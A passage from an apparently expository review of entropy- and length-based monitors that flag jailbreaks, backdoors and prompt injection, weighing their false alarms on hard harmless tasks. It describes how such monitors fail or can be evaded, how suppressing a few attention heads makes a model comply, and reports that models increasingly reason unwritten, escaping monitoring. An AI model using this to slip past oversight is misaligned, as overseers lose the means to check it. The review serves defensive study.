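| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 |

Replacing the highest single value with a running sum adds 12 to 14 points, and replacing entropy with surprisal adds a few more. Most of the gain therefore comes from adding up small deviations over many tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still use entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it. The better result with surprisal weakens any claim that the model's uncertainty reveals the attack, since a steady run of slightly surprising tokens is at least as good a signal.

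The advantage also depends on having seen the type of attack before. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one attack program out while setting the threshold and then tested on that program, mean F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49. Much of the fall is due to the changed mix of prompts, because the original error rates would give an F1 of only about 0.57 with 200 attacks among 1,012 harmless prompts. But windowed perplexity, which had been behind, also scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher in this test. With any fixed score of this kind, an attacker who knows how it is calculated can also search for prompts that keep it low.

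### Entropy trends in the middle layers

Detecting plainly worded harmful requests requires a different signal, if one exists. Nikolenko and colleagues looked for one in logit-lens entropies from the models' middle layers. On two of three models, their best-performing measure was monotonicity, the share of token-to-token steps at which entropy moves in the "harmful" direction.

Suppose the entropies along a prompt are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2. Entropy falls in three of the four steps, so the prompt scores 0.75 if falling entropy indicates harm and 0.25 if rising entropy does. Nikolenko and colleagues found that harmful prompts were associated with falling entropy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but with rising entropy in Gemma-7B. An operator would have to learn the direction for each model from labeled examples, and perhaps relearn it after further training.

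Nikolenko and colleagues took harmful prompts from three similar collections, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. They took harmless prompts from UltraChat, a set of routine requests to an assistant, and from the harmless part of WildJailbreak. They tested all six pairings of a harmful set with a harmless set, using equal numbers of prompts from each. About two-thirds of the way through the layers, monotonicity reached a mean AUROC of 0.941 on two of the models. It separated some pairings perfectly or almost perfectly.

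They then replaced the harmless prompts with a set from JailbreakBench that deliberately resembles harmful requests.

| Model | Mean AUROC, ordinary harmless prompts | Mean AUROC, look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUROC of 0.348 means the harmless prompt is scored as more harmful in 65% of pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. In the worst case, Llama with StrongREJECT, this happened in 91% of pairs.

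A score that ranks cases backwards is still informative, because an operator could reverse it. But the reversed score would get 0.652 on the look-alikes and 0.059 on ordinary prompts, so it would fail on most traffic, and neither direction works for both kinds of prompt.

Nikolenko and colleagues call the collapse a diagnostic rather than a failure. They present their work as a study of a signal, not as a finished detector, and they take the collapse to show that the signal responds to how a prompt is put together, not to whether it is harmful. They also expect most real traffic to be routine requests. If so, look-alikes would be rare and the results for ordinary prompts would be the better guide. On their account, the score is meaningful only relative to a chosen set of harmless prompts.

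That is a reasonable description of the experiment, but it does little to help an operator. The look-alikes include a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and one about approaching immigration authorities after overstaying a visa. People ask such questions for ordinary reasons, and a harm filter should be able to let them through.

Nikolenko and colleagues' explanation for the collapse also seems incomplete. They attribute it to overlap between the two groups of prompts, but complete overlap would lower the AUROC only to 0.5, not to 0.35 or 0.09. Mislabeling wouldn't explain those values either. One of the "harmless" prompts asks for an email that prompts a user for login credentials, which is close to phishing, but comparing harmful prompts with other harmful prompts would also push the AUROC toward 0.5. Something about the look-alikes produces the pattern more strongly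 than the harmful requests do.

Length or phrasing could explain the trend. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with perplexity, vocabulary, length and topic to future work, so their study cannot show that the trend provides more information than a word count would.

Some of the supplementary results suggest that simple properties of the text may matter. On Llama, monotonicity reached 0.931 at 12% of the model's depth, where the model has done little of its processing. An even simpler measure, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt, scored 0.930 at the first layer. A maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens, and the first layer reflects little beyond the tokens themselves. These figures make the missing comparisons important, though they don't prove that length or vocabulary explains the result.

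The collapse occurs on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic or wording, and most of these are easy to answer. The study does not show how a hard but harmless problem would score, because UltraChat is mostly routine requests and the study did not sort any prompts by difficulty. Nikolenko and colleagues also leave reasoning models and models with safety training to future work, which are the models most operators would be monitoring.

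### Surprisal at the start of a reply

A detector can also use the model's reply. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) propose SENTRY, a system that needs only the first ten tokens of a reply. They reason, much as Shen and colleagues do, that a model predicts the words of a refusal confidently, while a successful jailbreak pushes it into unfamiliar text.

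Although they describe the score as entropy, it is a weighted average of surprisal:

score = Σ wᵢ × (−ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i of its reply, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A token gets more weight if removing it changes the meaning of the sentence more. For example, a surprising noun counts for more than a surprising "the".

Rubenbauer and colleagues compared 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly worded harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores in each group, for five of their eight models.

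| Model | Harmless | Harmful, plain | Harmful, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

On Llama-2-7B, plain harmful requests score far below harmless ones because the model refuses all of them, and refusals are formulaic. On Falcon3-7B, the jailbreaks score low for the same reason, since none of them worked. Rubenbauer and colleagues do not count this against SENTRY, whose purpose is to catch jailbreaks that get past a model's other safeguards. But the score does not rise with the harmfulness of the request, so an operator looking for harmful requests in general would find many of them among the lowest scores.

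SENTRY caught only a third of the successful jailbreaks on Vicuna. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, because the method relies on a by-product of such training.

SENTRY sets its threshold at the score that a quarter of harmless prompts exceed, so its false-positive rate is high by design. An operator can set this threshold without any examples of attacks. The harmless prompts in the main test were simple ones, such as a question about the benefits of regular exercise.

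The threshold may also not carry over to other traffic. For Llama-3-8B, the 50 harmless prompts gave a threshold of 0.21. Rubenbauer and colleagues then scored a larger and more varied sample, drawn from 2,000 prompts, and counted any prompt the model did not refuse as harmless. In that sample, a quarter of the scores exceeded 0.34, and the middle half averaged 0.24. Judging by the quartiles, a threshold of 0.21 would flag roughly half of the larger sample, though the researchers conclude that the small sample generalizes fairly well. The shift is large, although some of the prompts counted as harmless probably were not, because a model can answer a harmful request.

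SENTRY does better than the middle-layer trends when harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Rubenbauer and colleagues tested it on 200 safe questions from XSTest that sound unsafe, 200 unsafe questions, and 200 jailbroken versions of the unsafe questions. On Llama-3-8B, it detected jailbreaks with an F1 of 0.81, against 0.54 for a small version of Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognize unsafe content. Both detectors were given only ten tokens of each reply, which is a severe handicap for Llama Guard. SENTRY's F1 scores of 0.81 for jailbreaks and 0.87 for the remaining prompts imply about 90 false alarms among the 400 prompts that were not jailbreaks, or 23%. It is unclear how many of these false alarms were on safe questions.

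The jailbreak template might also explain the result. For most models, all 50 jailbreaks used the same long template and differed only in the request inserted into it. The template had color names scattered through the text, along with instructions to adopt an unrestricted persona and reply in "cipher code". It might lead a model to open its reply in an unusual way even if the inserted request were harmless, such as one for a bread recipe.

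For a DeepSeek model's replies to jailbreaks, the lower quartile, upper quartile and average of the scores were all 0.81, so the model probably began most of its replies the same way whatever the request was. The high scores may therefore reflect the jailbreaks' strange template rather than the harmful requests. A fair test would put harmless requests into the same template and check whether the score falls.

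SENTRY's tests also lack hard questions. A difficult problem might raise the surprisal of a reply, but ten tokens often cover little more than an opening phrase such as "To solve this problem, we first need to". Difficulty might therefore affect SENTRY's score less than it would affect a score for the whole reply, but no experiment has tested this guess.

### When low entropy is the alarm

Some attacks make a model's output unusually predictable. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that force a model to produce a particular text, such as a link to a malicious website. The attacker may have trained a hidden trigger into the model (a backdoor) or slipped instructions into its input (prompt injection). In both cases, few next tokens are likely at each step, so the entropy of the output falls close to zero and stays there, a pattern the paper calls an entropy lull.

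The DualSentinel detector computes entropy from the 20 most likely tokens at each step. It averages the last five values and looks for averages that are steady and no higher than 0.01. An entropy of 0.01 means the model gives its most likely token a probability of about 99.9%. Six such averages in a row, which cover ten tokens, count as a lull. A shorter run also counts if the reply ends there, so the detector can catch brief attack texts.

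Harmless replies also contain lulls, for example when a model writes out a common phrase or idiom. DualSentinel therefore stops the reply and runs the prompt again with an added instruction to rephrase the task creatively. If the prompt is harmless, the model follows the new instruction and the lull usually disappears. If a trigger or planted instruction caused the lull, the model tends to produce the same fixed text again. DualSentinel confirms an attack only when the lull returns.

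In tests of the second check's effect, the system flagged more than 14% of harmless prompts without the check, and adding it cut that rate by at least half. The abstract calls the remaining false positives "near-zero", but the rate varied by model and task. On general instructions, the full system flagged 16% of harmless prompts with LLaMA-2-13B, 3% with Qwen2.5-14B and 4.8% with GPT-4o. On news articles to summarize, it had no false alarms with GPT-4o. Detection rates were mostly above 90%.

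The same experiments show that a perplexity threshold is of little use outside the setting it was made for. Pang and colleagues included a perplexity filter for comparison, using GPT-2 and a threshold of 25. It flagged every harmless instruction in the LLaMA-2-13B tests. Alon and Kamfonas, also using GPT-2, had found that a threshold of about 1,000 worked best for their prompts.

DualSentinel does not try to detect harmful requests. When a user asks in plain words for help with a crime, the model is still free to choose its wording, so its uncertainty need not drop. DualSentinel's success therefore doesn't contradict SENTRY's. But DualSentinel looks for very low uncertainty and SENTRY for very high, so an operator who ran both would treat either extreme as suspicious.

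Difficult work could also set off DualSentinel's alarm for low entropy. About half of the tokens in the competition mathematics that Wang and colleagues studied had an entropy below DualSentinel's limit of 0.01. A model that copies a long formula from one line to the next could easily write ten such tokens in a row. The second check might clear many of these cases, but it requires interrupting the reply and running the prompt again. Pang and colleagues tested general instructions and news summaries, so we don't know how often a hard proof would set off the alarm.

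## Does the spread of a model's attention add anything?

Attention entropy could in principle detect what next-token probabilities miss, because the two are only weakly correlated. One effective defense against jailbreaks now uses it as a control signal. But while attention entropy separates harmful prompts almost perfectly from one kind of harmless prompt, it hardly separates them from another. It also rises with text length and with the difficulty of harmless tasks.

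### The effect of length

An attention head scores every position available to it and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax. It then takes a list of numbers from each position, averages these lists using the weights, and adds the result to the model's representation of the token. Attention entropy measures only how spread out the weights are, not which positions receive them or what information the head takes from those positions.

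Raw attention entropy grows with the length of the text, from 3.3 bits for even attention over 10 tokens to about 10 bits over 1,000. Real heads rarely spread their attention evenly, but *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that if every attention score lies between fixed limits −B and B, the entropy over n positions is at least ln n − 2B (with natural logarithms), which rises with n.

Dividing the entropy by log n, the usual correction, doesn't remove the effect of text length. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that the normalized value still tends toward 1 as the text grows. This happens even when a head always gives one relevant token 1,000 times the weight of any other.

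| Tokens in view | Weight on the relevant token | Entropy (bits) | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 5.98 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.99 |

The head's preference is the same in every row, yet the normalized entropy rises from near its minimum to near its maximum. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) found this kind of dispersion in the heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. An alarm with a fixed threshold could therefore fire on long documents even after the correction. Computing entropy over a fixed number of recent tokens mostly avoids this problem, except on prompts too short to fill that window.

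### Heads with nothing to do

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to put them somewhere, usually on the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that this token received almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B on a typical prompt. They argue that this lets a head leave the model's representation almost unchanged, because the numbers it reads from the first token are very small.

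Normalizing the entropy doesn't help distinguish an idle attention head from an active one. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that focuses sharply on an apostrophe if one has just appeared, and otherwise attends to the first token. Suppose the head puts 80% of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others. Its entropy is 2.7 bits, or 0.27 after normalization. If the 80% moves to an apostrophe, the entropy stays the same, although the head has gone from idle to active.

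Averaging over heads also hides differences between them. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found that some heads have an entropy near zero whatever the token, while in others it changes from token to token. The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the entropy calculation. If two heads each focus entirely on a different token, the average of their entropies is 0 bits, but averaging their weights first, as Li and colleagues do across all heads, would give 1 bit.

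Newer designs make comparisons between models harder still. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe a gate that lets an attention head output nothing, so the head no longer needs to attend to the first token. In one earlier experiment, such gates cut that token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues also note that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, keep a running summary of the text instead of weighting each position by softmax. The usual attention entropy isn't defined for those layers.

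### Harder tasks spread attention too

Several studies of harmless tasks have found that attention is more diffuse on harder ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave language models questions in mathematics, science and common sense, and counted how many models answered each one correctly. In all six models whose attention they measured, attention entropy was higher on questions that fewer models answered correctly, with correlations of −0.41 to −0.48 between entropy and that count. They did not adjust entropy for length, so longer questions may account for part of this.

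Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) used one kind of task at increasing levels of difficulty and found that attention entropy in Mistral-7B rose with each level. Adding reasoning steps made the text longer but slightly lowered the entropy, from 5.043 to 4.937 at one level.

*Attention Maps Know When to Think* (2026) applies the link between attention entropy and difficulty to a model that outlines an object in a picture from a written description. Attention entropy was higher when the model's outline matched the correct one poorly, and it predicted with an AUROC of 0.870 whether step-by-step reasoning would improve the outline. That makes it useful for deciding when more computation is worthwhile. But an alarm that treated high attention entropy as a sign of danger would tend to go off on difficult but harmless tasks.

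### TERM: steering a model by its attention

The main recent safety use of attention entropy is *TERM*, a defense by Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). It compares the model's attention while it writes with its attention at the end of the prompt. They argue that absolute entropy values are unreliable, since a harmless prompt can produce broad attention and a jailbreak in a short template can produce concentrated attention.

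1. As the model reads the prompt, TERM computes the normalized attention entropy in one layer, over a limited window of recent tokens. It averages this over all heads and the last few prompt tokens to get a baseline.
2. At each step of the reply, it computes the same quantity for the most recent tokens, then subtracts the baseline and a small margin. A positive result means that attention has become more diffuse.
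3. It divides this deviation by a running estimate of the typical deviation and converts the result into an activation between 0 and 1.
4. It smooths the activations into a control signal, C. In the standard settings, the new C is half the old C plus half the current activation.
5. It multiplies what the layer adds to the representation of the most recent tokens by 1 − 9C, with a minimum of −1.

When C is near 0, the layer works almost normally. At C = 1/9 its contribution disappears, and from C = 2/9 upward it is fully reversed. One activation close to 1 raises C from 0 to about 0.5, so a full reversal can happen in a single step. Because step 3 divides the deviations by their typical size, a small steady rise in entropy can trigger as strong a response as a large one.

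Dang and colleagues tested TERM on seven kinds of jailbreak and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Jailbreaks blocked, without and with TERM | GSM8K accuracy, without and with TERM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1%, 97.0% | 86.9%, 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4%, 98.4% | 91.1%, 87.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3%, 89.3% | 88.3%, 88.2% |

These are large gains in safety, and the three models also refused fewer harmless questions that sound unsafe. Performance on harmless work fell by different amounts. Qwen2.5-7B solved about 50 fewer of the 1,319 mathematics problems, while Gemma-2-9B did almost as well as before.

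On a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the trade-off was worse. TERM blocked 103 of 650 jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, but let through 56 that the model had previously blocked. Of 550 harmless prompts, the model refused 33 that it had previously answered and answered only 9 that it had previously refused.

### Does TERM's signal detect harm?

Dang and colleagues describe the deviation as a control input, "not as a label of harmfulness". It sets how strongly TERM alters the model's processing as the model writes. In their example traces, harmless prompts also produce nonzero evidence.

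One of their own experiments supports this caution. They used C only as an alarm, without altering the model, on 650 jailbreaks and 550 harmless prompts per model. When high values counted as suspicious, as they do in the defense, the alarm caught almost no jailbreaks in the first 32 steps. When they instead used labeled examples to decide whether high or low values should count, it caught 77% of jailbreaks on average and flagged 4.4% of harmless prompts. Plain attention entropy did nearly as well, at 75% and 5.1%, but took longer to catch the jailbreaks.

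The jailbreaks therefore seem to have stood out mostly for their low values of C, even though TERM intervenes when C is high. I suspect much of the defense's success comes from how the intervention changes the model, not from using entropy to detect attacks. Dang and colleagues found that, at similar values of C, TERM could move some prompts toward refusal and others away from it, because it rescales whatever the layer was about to add.

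The choice of harmless prompts matters even more. Dang and colleagues measured, layer by layer in ten models, how well attention entropy separated three collections of harmful requests from two harmless sets. The best layers had AUROCs close to 1.0 against GSM8K, but against Harmless Instructions many layers were near 0.5 and some were lower.

GSM8K problems are short narratives with many numbers, while the harmful requests are mostly single sentences. Differences in length, format or subject could therefore produce the near-perfect scores. Dang and colleagues also relied on the GSM8K comparisons when choosing which layer to monitor. They caution against treating absolute attention entropy as a universal sign of harm.

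This is the closest available comparison between harmful requests and harmless problems that take some reasoning, but it doesn't match them for difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B solves 87% of GSM8K problems, so most of them are easy for it. As of late 2026, no known study compares attention entropy between harmful requests and equally hard harmless ones.

### Which heads respond to harmful content

Another approach is to find which heads respond to a harmful request, regardless of how widely they spread their attention. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, began with the "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal state that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured how strongly each head's output pushed the model along that direction when the model was given harmless instructions, harmful requests that it refused, and jailbroken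 versions of those requests that succeeded.

Of the 416 attention heads examined in Llama-3-8B, 118 responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. Under a jailbreak, 80 of these changed little, 21 (mostly in the earliest layers) pushed less toward refusal, and 17 in the middle layers pushed more.

Yin and colleagues then suppressed some of the 21 heads while the model read plain harmful requests. Suppressing eight of them made the model comply with 95% of the requests it would normally refuse, compared with 4% when they suppressed 21 heads chosen at random. A few particular heads can therefore determine whether the model refuses, although real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

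A single average across heads would miss much of this. The words of the jailbreak templates lowered the output of the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the strengthened heads by about the same amount, so the two changes nearly cancel when averaged. Attention entropy loses still more information because it doesn't measure what a head writes into the model's representation, so a head that responds to harmful content could have the same entropy as one that tracks punctuation.

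However, the study doesn't directly compare the two approaches. Yin and colleagues measured the heads' outputs, so the entropies of the same 118 heads, kept separate, might also reveal an attack.

They also built a detector that combines the most informative heads. With Llama-3-8B, its average F1 across ten collections of prompts was 0.888, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a model trained to recognize harmful content. With Llama-2-7B, its average F1 was only 0.752. The detector requires access to the model's internal state and labeled examples to choose the heads. It also wrongly flagged 58% of harmless prompts in a set designed to provoke false alarms.

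Individual attention heads may also respond to difficulty. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) found heads in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B that seemed to respond to easy mathematics problems and others that seemed to respond to hard ones. The evidence is mixed, because Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear pattern, and in one check on Qwen, altering random heads shifted the estimated difficulty more than altering the selected ones. If such heads exist, an alarm based on individual heads would need testing on hard but harmless problems.

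## Does longer reasoning mean a harder problem?

Reasoning length is the easiest complexity measure to collect, and it plausibly tracks difficulty, since harder problems usually take more steps and reasoning models write their steps out. In large models, harder problems get longer reasoning on average, but the length of any single reply is a weak guide to difficulty. In a small model that researchers built to test this relationship, length stopped tracking difficulty on unfamiliar problems. The newest large models can also solve some hard problems without writing any reasoning.

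### Problems that take people longer

Testing whether longer reasoning means a harder problem requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT used human response time. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), they gave people and reasoning models the same problems and compared how long the people took with how many tokens the models used. The published version covers seven kinds of task. MIT News reports in *The cost of thinking* that arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the ARC challenge took the most of both. In ARC puzzles, the solver works out a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one.

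*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations between reasoning length and response time for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The correlation was 0.97 across the seven tasks and averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind. The 0.97 rests on only seven points and mostly reflects large differences between tasks, such as grid puzzles taking more work than sums. The 0.57 matters more to an operator comparing replies to similar questions. It implies that length accounts for about a third of the variation in response time (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

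Prompt length could produce such a correlation by itself, because a longer question takes people longer to read and might also lead a model to write more. Arthur (2026) corrected for this in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. He gave 120 people 40 short puzzles each, from a set of 160. Each puzzle gives the beginning and end of a story, and the reader chooses which of two sentences better explains what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Arthur chose such puzzles because their form gives no clue to how hard they are.

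Longer puzzles did take people longer, with a correlation of 0.669. Arthur therefore used a partial correlation, which removes whatever prompt length predicts from both response time and reasoning length, then correlates what is left. With x for reasoning length, y for response time and z for prompt length, the formula is

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose prompt length also had a correlation of 0.5 with reasoning length (an invented figure). Controlling for prompt length would then reduce a raw correlation of 0.33 between model and human to about zero, because 0.5 × 0.669 is about 0.33.

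After the correction, reasoning length in Arthur's seven reasoning models correlated with human response time at 0.23 to 0.55. For DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning but wrote out its steps when asked, the correlation was 0.20. This was not statistically different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33, so part of the link may come simply from writing out steps.

Arthur also ran some models many times on each puzzle, with more randomness in their output, and averaged the lengths. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, this raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. The length of a single reply evidently depends a good deal on chance. Researchers can average over many replies, but an operator watching live traffic normally sees only one reply to each request.

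The link is weaker on visual puzzles. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) reanalyzed the MIT data for 400 ARC puzzles and found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 between human response time and the reasoning length of five models. For roughly bell-shaped data, this means that of two puzzles picked at random, the one that took people longer also drew the longer reasoning 55–60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

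Critics of the MIT study doubt that reasoning length reflects the work a problem needs. For example, a model can write lengthy reasoning for "2 + 2 = ?", which suggests a learned habit of wordiness. Hu and Wang replied by comparing easier and harder sums, such as those with two numbers or three, or with and without carrying. The two models they tested wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. This overstates the evidence, because the 48 are 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, which barely changed the length of arithmetic answers. Still, a uniform habit of wordiness would not produce such a consistent pattern.

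### A maze solver with known difficulty

Human response time measures how hard a problem is for people, which may differ from how hard it is for a model. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using mazes, for which a search algorithm gives an exact count of the work required.

The algorithm, A*, looks for the shortest path through a grid. For each cell it reaches, it adds the number of steps so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, and it explores the cell with the lowest total first. Every operation adds one entry to a log. Palod and colleagues used the number of operations, which equals the length of the log, as their measure of the maze's difficulty.

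The researchers generated 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells and trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on the mazes, their solutions and the logs of the A* search algorithm solving them. The model learned to write its own log before giving a path. If its reasoning length followed difficulty, its logs would be about as long as the A* logs for the same mazes.

The model found a correct path 80% of the time on new mazes from the same generator, and the length of its logs visibly increased with the mazes' true difficulty. This relationship disappeared on mazes of a different style.

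Palod and colleagues then tried 100 grids with no walls, where the solver only has to walk across and then up or down. The model solved 5 of them. On some, it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a valid path.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning length depends on how close a problem is to the training data, not on how much computation it needs. Their results clearly show that length stopped tracking difficulty on unfamiliar mazes. The evidence that length measures unfamiliarity is weaker, because they compared a few types of maze without measuring how far each type was from the training data. Either way, an alarm triggered by long reasoning would have gone off on some of the easiest problems the model was given.

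### From the maze solver to large models

Nobody can list everything in a commercial model's training data or say exactly how much work a real question requires. Palod and colleagues therefore argue for studying small models, where researchers can control both the training data and the difficulty of the problems. They add that the usual training of large reasoning models gives little reason to expect the length of the reasoning to match the difficulty of the problem. Developers typically reward a correct final answer regardless of the steps written before it.

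The maze solver differs from a large model in ways that could matter, though. It has a vocabulary of 944 tokens, it was trained on one kind of problem, and it learned by copying logs, with no reward for reaching the goal. A large model is trained on far more varied text, so fewer requests will differ from its training data as much as an empty grid differed from the maze solver's.

Learning by imitation may weaken the link between reasoning length and difficulty. Hu and Wang cite an experiment on distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. The stronger models had learned by trial and error, and their reasoning length had an average correlation of 0.64 with human response time. For the distilled models it was 0.34, although their reasoning looked much the same. The maze solver also learned by imitation, so its failure may be more typical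 of distilled models than of the models they learn from. That would still affect many operators, since distillation is a common way to reduce the cost of running a reasoning model.

The studies of large models do not refute Palod and colleagues, either. Sums, syllogisms and everyday stories are common in training text, so they resemble the familiar mazes, where length did follow difficulty. ARC puzzles are probably the least like ordinary text of the seven tasks, so Han-yu Wang's weak correlations on them would fit the maze result, though grids may also be hard for language models for other reasons. A decisive test would give a large model easy problems of a kind absent from its training data, which none of these studies did.

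### Long attempts that fail

Han-yu Wang separates two things that the time a solver works on a problem can reflect. Difficulty registration means that harder problems draw longer attempts. Deliberation allocation is how a solver spends further work once a problem has turned out to be hard. Two students might agree on which exam questions are hardest, but one might drop a hopeless question after a minute while the other writes three pages and still gets it wrong.

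On the ARC puzzles, failed attempts by the four models with the most data were longer than successful ones by 1.47 to 3.13 standard deviations of log length. If log lengths follow a bell curve, a random failed attempt would be longer than a random successful one 85–99% of the time. People's failed attempts were very slightly shorter than their successful ones.

Part of this gap arises because hard puzzles take longer and cause more failures, so Han-yu Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. Models' failed attempts lasted longer than their successful ones, but people's failed attempts were shorter. The ratio of failed to successful duration was about 1.9 times as high for models as for people. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so this compares different models on one puzzle, not repeated tries by one model.

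A task on intuitive judgments showed a similar pattern. The pattern was less clear in a third task, on reasoning about relations, partly because each model made only five to eight errors there.

People seem to give up on some puzzles early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied over 12 million games and found that chess players also adjust their effort, thinking longer in positions where more thought would help. Stronger players did this more.

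Compared with successful attempts of similar length, failed attempts at the visual puzzles contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm", and failed attempts at the relational problems repeated more phrases. Some of the extra text in failed attempts may therefore come from the model repeating itself without making progress. An operator who sees only a token count cannot tell whether the model needed a long reply to solve the problem or got stuck and never solved it.

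### Length hidden inside other measures

Length can also distort measures that appear to describe something else. As a model writes, the list of numbers that makes up its internal state changes with each token, so the states form a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, describe such paths by their directness:

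directness = distance from start to end / total length of the path

Directness is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a path that returns to its starting point. Someone might propose low directness as an alarm because it looks like a sign of a confused model.

Longer paths tend to be less direct even when nothing else about them changes. If every step has length 1 and a random direction, the path ends about √N from its start after N steps. Dividing that distance by the path's length, N, gives a directness of about 1/√N, which is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

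Gjølbye and colleagues measured paths on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. In the raw data, harder problems had less direct paths. They then predicted each path's directness from its length and subtracted the prediction from the actual value. After this correction, the relationship reversed, and harder problems had paths that were more direct than their length would predict. In programming, the median rank correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was +0.41 for six reasoning models and close to zero for comparable models without reasoning training. The reasoning models' median was +0.26 in logic and +0.05 in mathematics.

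An alarm for low directness would therefore have fired on hard problems mainly because their answers were long. Many other scores need the same check for length, including any maximum or running total over a reply. Difficulty must be matched separately, because directness still varied with difficulty in programming and logic after the correction for length. An alarm based on the corrected score could still fire on harmless hard problems.

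### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Written reasoning can also continue after the model has, in effect, settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with multiple-choice questions. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state.
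- They cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once.
- They had another language model read the text so far and say whether it had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, but the reader of the text could identify the answer only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates, so the written steps seem to have contributed to the answer. The contrast was much sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B.

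Boppana and colleagues then stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning text on an easy question can therefore be unnecessary, and its length makes the question look harder than it is.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) got a similar result with a simpler intervention, which made words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" less likely to appear while a model solved mathematics problems. This cut about 1,000 tokens per answer at every level of difficulty, and accuracy barely changed. A good part of the length therefore didn't depend on how hard the problem was.

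The content of the reasoning can be more informative than its length, because a token count doesn't distinguish a real change in the model's answer from filler. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in replies where the probe also detected a large shift in the predicted answer.

### Reasoning that is never written down

Surplus text makes easy problems look hard, but length understates difficulty when a model does part of its reasoning without writing it down. This is possible because every token takes a full run of the model, and the model can work on the problem during those runs.

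The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 gives the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take those students about 6 minutes. These times estimate how difficult the problems are, not how long the model ran.

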